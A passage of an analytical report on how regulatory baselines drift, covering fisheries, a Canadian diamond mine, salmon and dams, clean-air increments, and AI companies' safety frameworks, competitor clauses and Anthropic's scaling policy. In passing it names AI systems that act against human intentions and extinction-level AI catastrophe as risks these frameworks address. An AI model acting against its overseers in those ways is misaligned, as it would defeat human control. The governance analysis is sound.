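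Differences between generations can help researchers reconstruct what has been lost. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, reported on what fishers thought about the supply of Murray cod. Their opinions changed so steadily with age that he took this as a clear sign of how the supply was changing.

More recent historical work has changed official baselines. According to Alleway and colleagues, researchers in eastern Australia reconstructed snapper catches from up to 60 years before the starting point of the official stock assessment, and managers moved the start of their modelling to an earlier date. Researchers in the Baltic did the same for cod, using records from before the Second World War, when stocks were larger and fishing was lighter.

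Fixing a baseline doesn't help much if the date is too late. According to The Solutions Journal, laws often require a fish population to recover to its level of, say, 20 years earlier, when it was already depleted. If a stock stood at 1,000 tonnes 50 years ago, 300 tonnes 20 years ago and 150 tonnes today, such a law would require managers to double it. Even if they succeeded, the stock would still be 70 percent below its level of 50 years ago, because most of the decline happened before the baseline date.

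The earliest possible baseline isn't obviously right either. Alleway and colleagues object to baselines that imagine a pristine landscape without people, because Indigenous communities have managed many such places for thousands of years, and colonial governments used the idea of untouched land to justify taking it from them. Outdated baselines can also mislead, since people who are used to a species being rare may see its recovery as an invasion. Somebody has to choose a date, because the records can't show which past state is worth returning to.

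### When a mine becomes the setting for its own extension

In *When projects change after assessment*, Ehrlich describes how both problems arise in Canada's Northwest Territories. He manages environmental impact assessment for the Mackenzie Valley Environmental Impact Review Board, which examines proposed mines and other developments there. He reports that a growing number of proposals would change projects that have already been assessed, for example by adding a pit, raising a waste dam or operating for more years.

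One of them was the Diavik Diamond Mine, on an island in the Arctic tundra. At the original hearings in 1998, Indigenous Elders spoke about the island from their own experience of it before mining. In 2018 the company proposed a major amendment that would let it put processed kimberlite, the crushed rock left after diamond extraction, into the mine's pits and underground workings. By then the Elders from the first hearings had died. Nobody had practised traditional activities at the site for 20 years, and a generation had known the island only as an industrial area. Some matters were less controversial in the second assessment than in the first, and Ehrlich thinks this was partly because people were comparing the proposal with a mine rather than an untouched island.

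Ehrlich uses "creeping baseline" mainly to describe this fading of memory. But the Review Board would have had to choose a baseline for the amendment even if every Elder had lived to attend the second hearing. If "baseline" means existing conditions, it includes the original mine, and the assessment covers only what the amendment adds.

A hypothetical valley has 1,000 hectares of undisturbed grazing land for caribou. A new mine takes 100 of them, and five later extensions take 40 each. Each extension removes between 4.4 and 5.4 percent of the land left at the time, which an assessor might well call minor. Together, the mine and its extensions remove 30 percent of the original land. If the company had asked for all 300 hectares at the start, the people consulted might have refused.

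Ehrlich notes that a developer who did this on purpose would be guilty of project splitting, dividing a development into pieces too small to attract a rigorous assessment. Amendments made decades later can have the same result without that intention. He adds that original assessments seldom help, because they describe the proposed project but usually don't state the maximum acceptable development or impact. An official who receives the fourth amendment therefore usually has no limit to check it against.

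In the Diavik case, the Review Board dealt with this by using two terms. It judged what the amendment would change against "background", meaning the current, disturbed setting, including the original mine and everything the owner already had permission to do. It judged the combined effect of the amendment, the original mine and other developments against "baseline", meaning the situation before any industrial activity in the area. In the caribou example, the fifth extension would cause a loss of 5.4 percent against background and bring the total loss to 30 percent against baseline, and the Board would have to consider both figures.

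Developers had been using the words less consistently. In an assessment for an extension of another diamond mine, Ekati, the company used "baseline" both for conditions before any development and for conditions with a large mine already operating. In the clean-up of the abandoned Giant Mine, the word meant the condition of the site after the mine closed. A reader of those assessments could easily see a small change from an already damaged state and conclude that the total damage was small.

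Comparing current conditions with pre-industrial ones requires some knowledge of what was there, and the Board relied partly on Indigenous Traditional Knowledge, which passes between generations. In the 2018 assessment, Indigenous groups could still describe the island's cultural value although people no longer used the site, and their evidence was an important factor in the Board's conclusions. The Board has also required some mining companies to support cultural camps on the land while the mines operate, so that families keep using nearby areas and the knowledge survives. Even if everyone's memory were perfect, the separate baseline for cumulative effects would still be necessary, because it addresses a problem with the rule.

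Even with two baselines, the Board must still decide when to stop. A total loss of 30 percent may or may not be acceptable, and Ehrlich describes such conclusions as depending on society's values, which also change. But the method requires the Board to consider the total before it decides, which neither FDA's device reviewers nor the officials who raised the computer limits had to do.

### How American dams entered the baseline for salmon

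American law has a standard for the total in one area, the protection of endangered species. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species. An agency that wants to build or operate something consults a wildlife agency, which for salmon is the National Marine Fisheries Service. The Fisheries Service then writes a biological opinion on whether the action would jeopardize the species.

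Under the rules, the "environmental baseline" for these opinions includes the past and present effects of all human activities in the area, and the expected effects of federal projects that have already been through consultation. A project's expected effects therefore become part of the baseline once consultation ends, possibly years before anyone builds anything. The Review Board's "background" can also include activity that hasn't happened yet, because it covers whatever the mine owner has permission to do.

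In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided how the Fisheries Service could use such a baseline. The case concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers in the Pacific Northwest. Young salmon and steelhead must pass several of these dams to reach the sea, and a very large share of them die. In 2000 the Fisheries Service found that operating the dams as planned would jeopardize eight listed species. In 2004 it issued a new opinion covering the next ten years of operation and thirteen listed species, and found no jeopardy to any of them. The court noted that the Service did not cite any improvement in the condition of the fish or the effects of the dams in the new opinion.

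The result changed because the method had changed:

1. The Fisheries Service put the dams themselves into the baseline.
2. It decided that some operations, such as those for irrigation, flood control and power generation, weren't a matter of choice for the agencies running the dams. It put those in the baseline too.
3. It constructed a "reference operation", an imaginary way of running the dams that it considered the best possible for the fish.
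4. It compared the proposed operation with the reference operation.
5. It would consider the wider condition of the species only if the difference between the two was appreciable.

Of 100 hypothetical young salmon that set off downstream, 20 die from causes unconnected with the dams, 30 die because of the dams even under the reference operation, and 5 more die because of the proposed operation. Under the 2004 method, the Fisheries Service asks whether the difference between 50 survivors and 45 is appreciable. If it isn't, the analysis ends without the Service having to consider whether a species can last when only 45 of every 100 young fish reach the sea.

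The court rejected the opinion on three main grounds. The first concerned which operations belonged in the baseline. Congress had told the agencies to provide flood control, irrigation and power, but had not specified exactly how or how much, so they had considerable choice in running the dams. The court accepted that the dams' existence belonged in the baseline, but not their operation, which was the action under review. In the example, some of the 30 deaths would then count as effects of the action rather than as part of the baseline.

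The court's second ground concerned the comparison itself. If only an appreciable worsening counts, the court reasoned, an agency could destroy a species gradually as long as each step was modest. It called this a "slow slide into oblivion". This is the erosion argument from the beginning of the report, with "appreciable" as the limit on how much harm each step may do. The Fisheries Service had to add the effects of the action to the existing conditions and ask whether the result would jeopardize the species.

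The third ground was that the Fisheries Service had considered only whether the species would survive and had ignored their chances of recovery. A species can survive long after recovery has become impossible, so a population could fall a long way before an action failed a test of survival alone. Summing up the 2004 analysis, the judges said that "the dead fish were really alive" under its framework.

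The Fisheries Service objected that adding an action's effects to earlier damage would make each agency answer for harm done by others, and would block every federal action once a species was in jeopardy. The Ninth Circuit replied that jeopardizing a species means causing new harm. An agency may still act if its action leaves the species no worse off or improves its chances. It may not push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction, or further harm one already in jeopardy.

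Under the ruling, the baseline still moves to include earlier projects. But it is now one part of a sum, which officials compare with a fixed standard, the survival and recovery of the species. In the worked example at the start of the report, the regulator would still take 145 as the current level when an applicant asked to add 5, but would then have to decide whether 150 was acceptable. An up-to-date baseline helps with that decision because it shows how much harm already exists.

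However, the standard is harder to apply than a tolerance of 5 points. Biologists have to judge, often with little data, where precarious survival ends and likely extinction begins, and an agency under pressure can still place that line conveniently low. The litigation over the dams also continued, and Simon (2016), in the district court decision *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, again found against the Fisheries Service.

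### Later changes to the definition

In 2019 the Fisheries Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which covers most land animals and freshwater species, gave the environmental baseline its own definition. The baseline is the condition of the species in the area without the consequences of the proposed action. It still includes past and present human activities and federal projects that have completed consultation. The new text added the consequences of ongoing agency activities and existing facilities that the agency has no discretion to change.

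That addition follows the court's distinction between dams an agency can't remove and operations it can alter. It also gives an agency a strong reason to argue that it lacks discretion. If a dam operator can show that it has no choice about some release of water, the resulting deaths count as background rather than as effects of its action.

The two agencies were much less willing to concede the other main point. In explaining the 2019 rule, they rejected the idea that existing conditions alone can put a species in "baseline jeopardy", although the Ninth Circuit had written of species that baseline conditions already jeopardized. They also said they didn't have to identify a tipping point for each species. An agency can follow the 2019 rule and still add the action's effects to the baseline, but outsiders will find it harder to check how close the total is to a tipping point if the agency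 hasn't identified one.

A 2024 revision made smaller changes. It specified that the facilities and activities in question were those of federal agencies, and dropped the word "ongoing". It also allowed the wildlife agencies to require measures that offset harm to a species. In November 2025 the two wildlife agencies proposed restoring the 2019 definition and removing the offset provision. Under all these versions, a federal project enters the baseline when its consultation is complete, so protection against gradual loss still depends on how seriously officials assess the total harm.

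### A fixed allowance for clean air

The US Clean Air Act sets a numerical limit on the gradual loss of clean air. National standards cap air pollution across the country, but some places had air much cleaner than the standards required. Under those standards alone, industry could have polluted these places up to the cap one factory at a time. When Congress amended the law in 1977, it therefore set a maximum rise, called an increment, above the pollution level at a starting date.

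Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set increments for them in 2010. The table gives the permitted rise in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Type of area | Rise in the annual average | Rise in the 24-hour level |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, mainly large national parks and wilderness areas | 1 | 2 |
| Class II, most of the country | 4 | 9 |
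| Class III, where a state chooses to allow more industry | 8 | 18 |

The starting level in each area is its baseline concentration. For PM2.5, the first company to submit a complete application for a large new source of pollution after the trigger date of 20 October 2011 fixes the area's baseline. From then on, new emissions from both large and small sources use up the allowance. Emissions from large sources built after October 2010 also count against it, even if they came before that application.

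Before a large plant gets its permit, the company must model how much pollution the plant would add and show that the combined rise stays within the increment. It must also install the best available pollution controls, which makes the increment last longer. If pollution would reach the national standard before using up the increment, the national standard applies. In a Class II area that starts at 30 micrograms over 24 hours, pollution can rise by only 5, because the national limit is 35.

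Here is a possible sequence in a Class II area where the baseline turns out to be 15 micrograms over 24 hours. For simplicity, all the plants affect the same spot.

| Event | Change | Allowance used, out of 9 | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station A gets a permit | +4 | 4 | 19 |
| Cement works B gets a permit | +3 | 7 | 22 |
| Factory C applies to add 3.5 and is refused | 0 | 7 | 22 |
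| A fits better filters | −2 | 5 | 20 |
| C applies again and gets a permit | +3.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

C would add less than A did, and under a moving baseline with a tolerance of 4, it would have passed the first time. The state refuses it because A and B have used most of the allowance. The limit stays at 24 as the level rises and falls, but the area can still gain new industry because A makes room for C when it cuts its emissions.

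### How the allowance can leak

The increments limit only the pollution added after the baseline is set, and the baseline includes earlier pollution. It is set when the first large source applies, so any growth in small sources before then raises it. If small workshops and extra traffic raise the level from 15 to 18 before that date, an increment of 9 puts the limit at 27 instead of 24. Growth in small sources after that date uses up the increment, but many of them never have to prepare an increment analysis. States are supposed to review the total periodically, and if they don't, the next large applicant may be the first to discover that little of the increment is left.

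Treating small effects as zero can bring the original problem back. EPA uses "significant impact levels" to identify contributions too small to matter, and for PM2.5 over 24 hours the threshold has been 1.2 micrograms. In the example, only 0.5 remains after C gets its permit. Plant D would add 1, which is below the threshold. If the state therefore counts D's contribution as zero and permits it, the pollution level rises to 24.5, and the state can permit plants E and F the same way. Despite the fixed allowance, each plant would then be judged against a baseline that includes the earlier plants' pollution, and any addition below 1.2 would pass. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the provisions that could have allowed such automatic exemptions for fine particles, after EPA had conceded that they were flawed. EPA later issued significance levels as guidance, so the permitting authority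 must justify using them in each case.

The accounting can also be disputed. Monitors can't separate the particles that count against the allowance from those in the baseline, so officials usually calculate the rise from emissions records and computer models. In the early 2000s, EPA and North Dakota disagreed about whether power stations had already used up the sulfur dioxide increment at Theodore Roosevelt National Park. Much of the argument was about which emissions to assign to the baseline. If officials assume that old plants polluted heavily at the starting date, the rise since then looks smaller.

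Even when the parties dispute a calculation, they have a common unit, since a power station and a cement works both add micrograms of the same particles. A cumulative budget for AI models would need some equivalent. The increments also share a drawback with the fixed baseline in the first section, because whoever applies first gets the allowance. A power station built decades ago may hold most of an area's allowance while a cleaner and more useful factory has to wait, or pay the station to reduce its emissions. The limit applies to the total, regardless of who uses the allowance, so a state that wants to favour the better project has to reserve some of it in advance or persuade an existing plant to give some up.

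## AI developers' safety frameworks and their competitor clauses

AI companies have no shared limit on risk like the one on air pollution. Each decides how much risk to accept, and the leading companies explain how they decide in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Several of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has a similar model with weaker safeguards, so one company's release can become part of the baseline for the next.

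### Where a baseline enters a safety framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces AI developers' safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. The frameworks cover only the most severe dangers, mainly major cyberattacks, AI systems that act against human intentions, and assistance with weapons of mass destruction. According to Williams and colleagues, thirteen organisations had a framework by October 2025. At least six compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

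A framework usually has two thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards, such as expert-level skill in biology. When a model reaches it, the company adds protections such as filters that block dangerous requests and better security against model theft. A deployment threshold sets how low the remaining risk must be before the company can release the model or train it further.

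A moving baseline can loosen either threshold. At the capability threshold, a company may decide that its model adds little to what criminals can already get, and so never add the safeguards. At the deployment threshold, a company that already has the safeguards may conclude that they achieve little while a competitor's model lacks them.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses two baselines, "pre-AI" (for example, the technology of 2023) and "post-AI" (including the models already available).

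Suppose 2 in 100 would-be attackers could complete a difficult step in making a weapon with the tools of 2023. With the best model already released, 6 could, and with a company's new model, 8 could. The new model's increase is 6 over the pre-AI baseline but only 2 over the post-AI one. A company that requires safeguards at an increase of 5 would add them only if it used the pre-AI baseline. If the new model is released and the next one raises the figure to 10, the increase over the post-AI baseline is 2 again.

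Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that they do not consistently specify the baseline. A company that reports a small increase in risk without naming the baseline may be leaving out most of the change since 2023. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time that risk becomes unacceptably high. Disclosure would help outsiders notice a ratchet, but stopping one depends on developers being prepared to reduce the combined risk, and a single company can do little about the risk from its rivals' models.

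The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were the six companies compared below, raises three objections to a fixed baseline. It could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

The objection about competitors is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, which doesn't show that the company's model is safe. The objection about other changes is a fair criticism of a baseline frozen in 2023. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since then, an evaluator may attribute to AI an increase in risk that the equipment caused. But the evaluator could correct this by using today's equipment in the comparison while still excluding the newer AI models. That would account for technical change outside AI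 without letting each new model raise the baseline for the next.

The Forum also acknowledges that a moving baseline can let small increases in risk build up across the industry, which it calls "risk creep", and that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. It suggests, as one option, that developers keep their standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but the commitment would loosen if the peers loosened their standards together.

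### What the six companies' clauses allow

The table summarises the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

| Company and date of framework | Effect of the comparison | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures | The other developer's actions pose a serious risk to the world; Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |
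| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards in one area if another developer has a system of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones | OpenAI rigorously confirms the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and shares evidence of this |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust recommended security levels | The model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
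| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model | The comparison is part of the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Counts the capability a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models | The comparison is part of the risk assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Counts material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The comparison is part of the threshold |

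OpenAI set the most demanding conditions for using its competitor clause. Anthropic's clause applied if another developer had passed the threshold or was about to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, though, Anthropic had also promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. If the baseline already includes a rival's product, a new model may never count as dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. The company then doesn't have to lower those safeguards or announce an exception, because they never applied. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" could refer mainly to search engines, but Williams and colleagues note that it might include other AI models.

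Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model would let a terrorist carry out an attack. The attack doesn't depend on any particular model, so Meta's test, read literally, would put neither above the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but still said that its security recommendations would have limited social value unless the whole field applied them. The earlier version, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, compared security only with that of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September wording, as collected by Williams and colleagues, refers to public models with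 weaker security and sets no condition about their record. A clean record was weak evidence of safety anyway, since a model can be dangerous for years before anyone uses it to cause a catastrophe.

### Checking a competitor's model

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish three things about a world it can only partly observe. Williams and colleagues set them out as steps:

1. The competitor's model has passed a capability threshold.
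2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Measuring capability is hard even for the company that built the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections, known as ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company that overestimates its own model's capability adds extra safeguards, but overestimating a competitor's model is dangerous because it can justify removing safeguards. The company may also have to rely on the competitor's announcements, which can be exaggerated, or on tests that aren't comparable with its own.

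Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A competitor may keep some of them secret, and others may not show in the model's answers. Two companies can also reach similar protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar filter is weak evidence that a model is less protected. Companies have sometimes evaluated models together, which could help, but Williams and colleagues think developers lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

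The last step requires a definition of a meaningful increase. Anthropic's clause used the word "small" and OpenAI's used "meaningfully", and neither gave a number. For misuse, the company would also have to check the three conditions described earlier: that criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining the two models. Suppose the riskier model is obscure and users have to run it on their own expensive hardware. A criminal who already uses a famous chatbot may never find it or manage to run it, so removing the chatbot's filters would make that criminal more dangerous. A criminal who can use both models might combine better chemistry advice from one with better code from the other.

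Errors can accumulate across the three steps. If a company gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only about half the time. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how accurate companies are. The frameworks Williams and colleagues examined didn't explain how the companies would carry out the steps.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

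Williams and colleagues argue that standards could fall in two ways even if every assessment were accurate. The first is a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to stay competitive, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. The second, slower way is the "boiling frog" pattern described in the first section.

OpenAI wrote in its framework that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and its promise to stay more protective than the other developer does limit such a race. Suppose its safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival with a similar model scores 40. OpenAI may lower its score to 41 but no further. If every other company makes the same promise, none of them will fall below the rival. But OpenAI's standard could drop by more than half in one decision, if the company also judged that overall risk would not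 meaningfully increase. And if the rival later falls to 20, the minimum for everyone else falls with it.

The promise protects less against gradual erosion. A company can remain the safest in the industry while its models become more capable and the total risk grows. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses this only if it applies to the combined effect of successive changes.

Companies have their own reasons to keep safeguards. A good safety record can attract customers, partners and staff. Williams and colleagues also warn of legal liability. A company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later removed it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. This risk may discourage companies from using an open exception like OpenAI's. It would deter them less when the comparison is built into the threshold, because the company may never have installed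 the safeguard.

### Smaller steps and more developers

A company can also stay under a limit on marginal risk by splitting its progress into smaller releases, as in the first section's worked example. Critics of marginal risk have suggested that it would be more sensible to limit the rate of increase, since companies couldn't avoid that limit by taking smaller steps. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, though, because if ten companies could each add 1 percentage point a month, the total could rise by 10 points a month.

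Critics also point out that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, depending on who counts as one. If they contribute equally and their risks simply add up, each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of the total. A total risk of 30 percent would then mean at least 3 percent per company, which is still far too high for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. On this view, assessing only a company's marginal risk shouldn't make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

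This calculation is flawed because catastrophic risks overlap, as in the first section's example of three developers. A commenter offered the full version in reply to the critics. In it, the 80 percent is each developer's chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system decides the outcome. That system has a 10 percent chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later dangerous ones.

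| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points of risk, far less than a third of the 89 percent total, so marginal risk looks even more reassuring than the critics assumed. On balance this helps the critics' case, because the total is just as high.

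The example treats the developers as independent, but they use similar technology and may succeed or fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where either all of them build a dangerous system or none does, the chance of catastrophe is 72 percent however many there are, so the second and third developers add no risk. Competition has the opposite effect, increasing the risk that a new developer adds. If a third developer makes everyone hurry, and the chance that the first system is safe falls from 10 to 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 94 percent. The third developer then adds almost 8 points, but an assessment of its own model alone would miss most of that increase.

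Some developers would deny that their presence adds risk at all, because they think a careful company at the front of the field makes a good outcome more likely through its research and its influence on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position close to this. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If that is right, a company's marginal risk could be negative. But the company would have to estimate its own good influence, which is even harder to measure than a competitor's filters.

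At risks as high as those in the example, every developer would be safer if all of them stopped. But each company's marginal test covers only the case where that company stops alone, so every project can pass even when all the companies would prefer an agreement to end the projects.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its answer to this problem more than once. According to Williams and colleagues, its 2023 policy let it loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and only after consulting government authorities. One example of such an emergency was a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help with defence.

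In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this exception with the broader clause in the table. The new clause no longer required an imminent catastrophe or a defensive purpose, and Anthropic now justified the exception by saying that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The main commitment was still strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

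Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic explained that total risk depends on all developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

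An appendix describes when competitors' behaviour does create a commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, the appendix has three scenarios:

- **Anthropic leads.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
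- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and will delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

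In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind, which is the case that worries critics most. Suppose Anthropic leads by six months and needs nine months of safety work. It would have to delay while it had a significant lead, but once the competitor caught up, it could resume with the work unfinished.

The new structure also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. The 2024 clause kept safeguards in place unless Anthropic had a reason to lower them, whereas the appendix to version 3 obliges Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. Because competitors' safeguards are so hard to check, the commitment to match careful companies may rarely apply, even when those companies are careful.

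The new policy is arguably firmer about safeguards that Anthropic already has. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, and expects to do so whatever other companies do. The 2024 clause would have let it lower such safeguards. The commitment to adopt better safeguards also means that the comparison can sometimes tighten standards, as can the European transport rule that requires new systems to match the state of the art.

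The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The actual exception is broader, since the competitor may only be close to developing such a model. But Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

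In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises others had relied on. That could make later agreements harder, which matters for a policy based on what competitors can be trusted to do. In a second post with the same title, thezvi points out that the industry-wide recommendations are meant to describe what safety requires. If so, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough, whatever its reasons. thezvi also calls the policy a plan of action there, not a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although it described many of the changes as clarifications.

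### What Risk Reports add

The most useful safeguard against a hidden ratchet in version 3 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each danger after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited because competitors have similar models.

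If Anthropic finds that systems like its own create a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

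This resembles how the Mackenzie Valley Review Board assessed the Diavik mine, considering both the latest change and the total since before industry arrived. Neither approach sets a maximum. Anthropic must disclose a high total, but it can still go ahead. Anthropic also decides whether the total is high and whether the marginal argument played a major role.

The rule for extra reports between the regular ones uses a moving baseline sensibly, because the baseline moves only after Anthropic has examined the risk. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For example, say "significantly" means 10 points, and Anthropic has analysed a model that scores 100. If it then releases unanalysed models at 104, 108 and 112, the last one triggers an analysis because it is compared with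 100 and not with 108.

Outside reviewers can check some of this. Version 3.4 requires external review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined part of the August report with access to a private version and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low.

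If the absolute risk is low, a company doesn't need to argue that competitors make its own contribution unimportant. The main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are also about its own models, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A report that found a high absolute risk would be a much harder test of the new procedure.

### The threshold for automated research

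Whether a model counts as "highly capable" depends on another comparison. Anthropic uses the term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so this threshold helps determine when the appendix applies. Version 3.0 used a baseline with fixed dates. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It can also cross if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

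Suppose the fastest sustained pace without AI help was 10 units a year, and progress without AI would by now have slowed to 5. If AI keeps the pace at 10, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold, which also requires a pace of 20. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect a process that feeds on itself, and a steady pace suggests that the existing trend may just be continuing. A purely counterfactual test would give an earlier warning in this case, but it might also be triggered when nothing was accelerating.

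The historical comparison has some protection against a ratchet because it excludes periods when AI contributed significantly, so AI-driven progress can't raise the bar for the next judgment. But someone has to decide what caused a fast year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speedup. If a company attributes a sustained speedup to more staff or computing power, the faster pace may become part of the baseline.

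Small differences in that baseline could change the result. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. A baseline 2% lower would have raised that to just over 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

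On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that acting on a forecast has an advantage because the research behind faster progress is already complete by the time that progress shows up in test results. But forecasts are also harder to check, since Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of them.

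The appendix covers models that Anthropic already has and those it will imminently develop. But a forecast about the pace of research doesn't establish which model will be highly capable, or whether a competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Five days before the filing, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

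At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a proactive step and said no security or safety risk had caused it. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause in this way at any time, but the appendix requires a pause only if the company has the necessary evidence about its competitors.

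## Open-weight releases judged against models already released

Anthropic can pause or withdraw a model because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights after release, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them and pass them on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system built so that no single party can control what people share.

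The last premise of the erosion argument is that nobody reverses a permission. That premise therefore always holds for open weights, and a published model stays in the baseline for every later model.

### The 2024 framework for marginal risk

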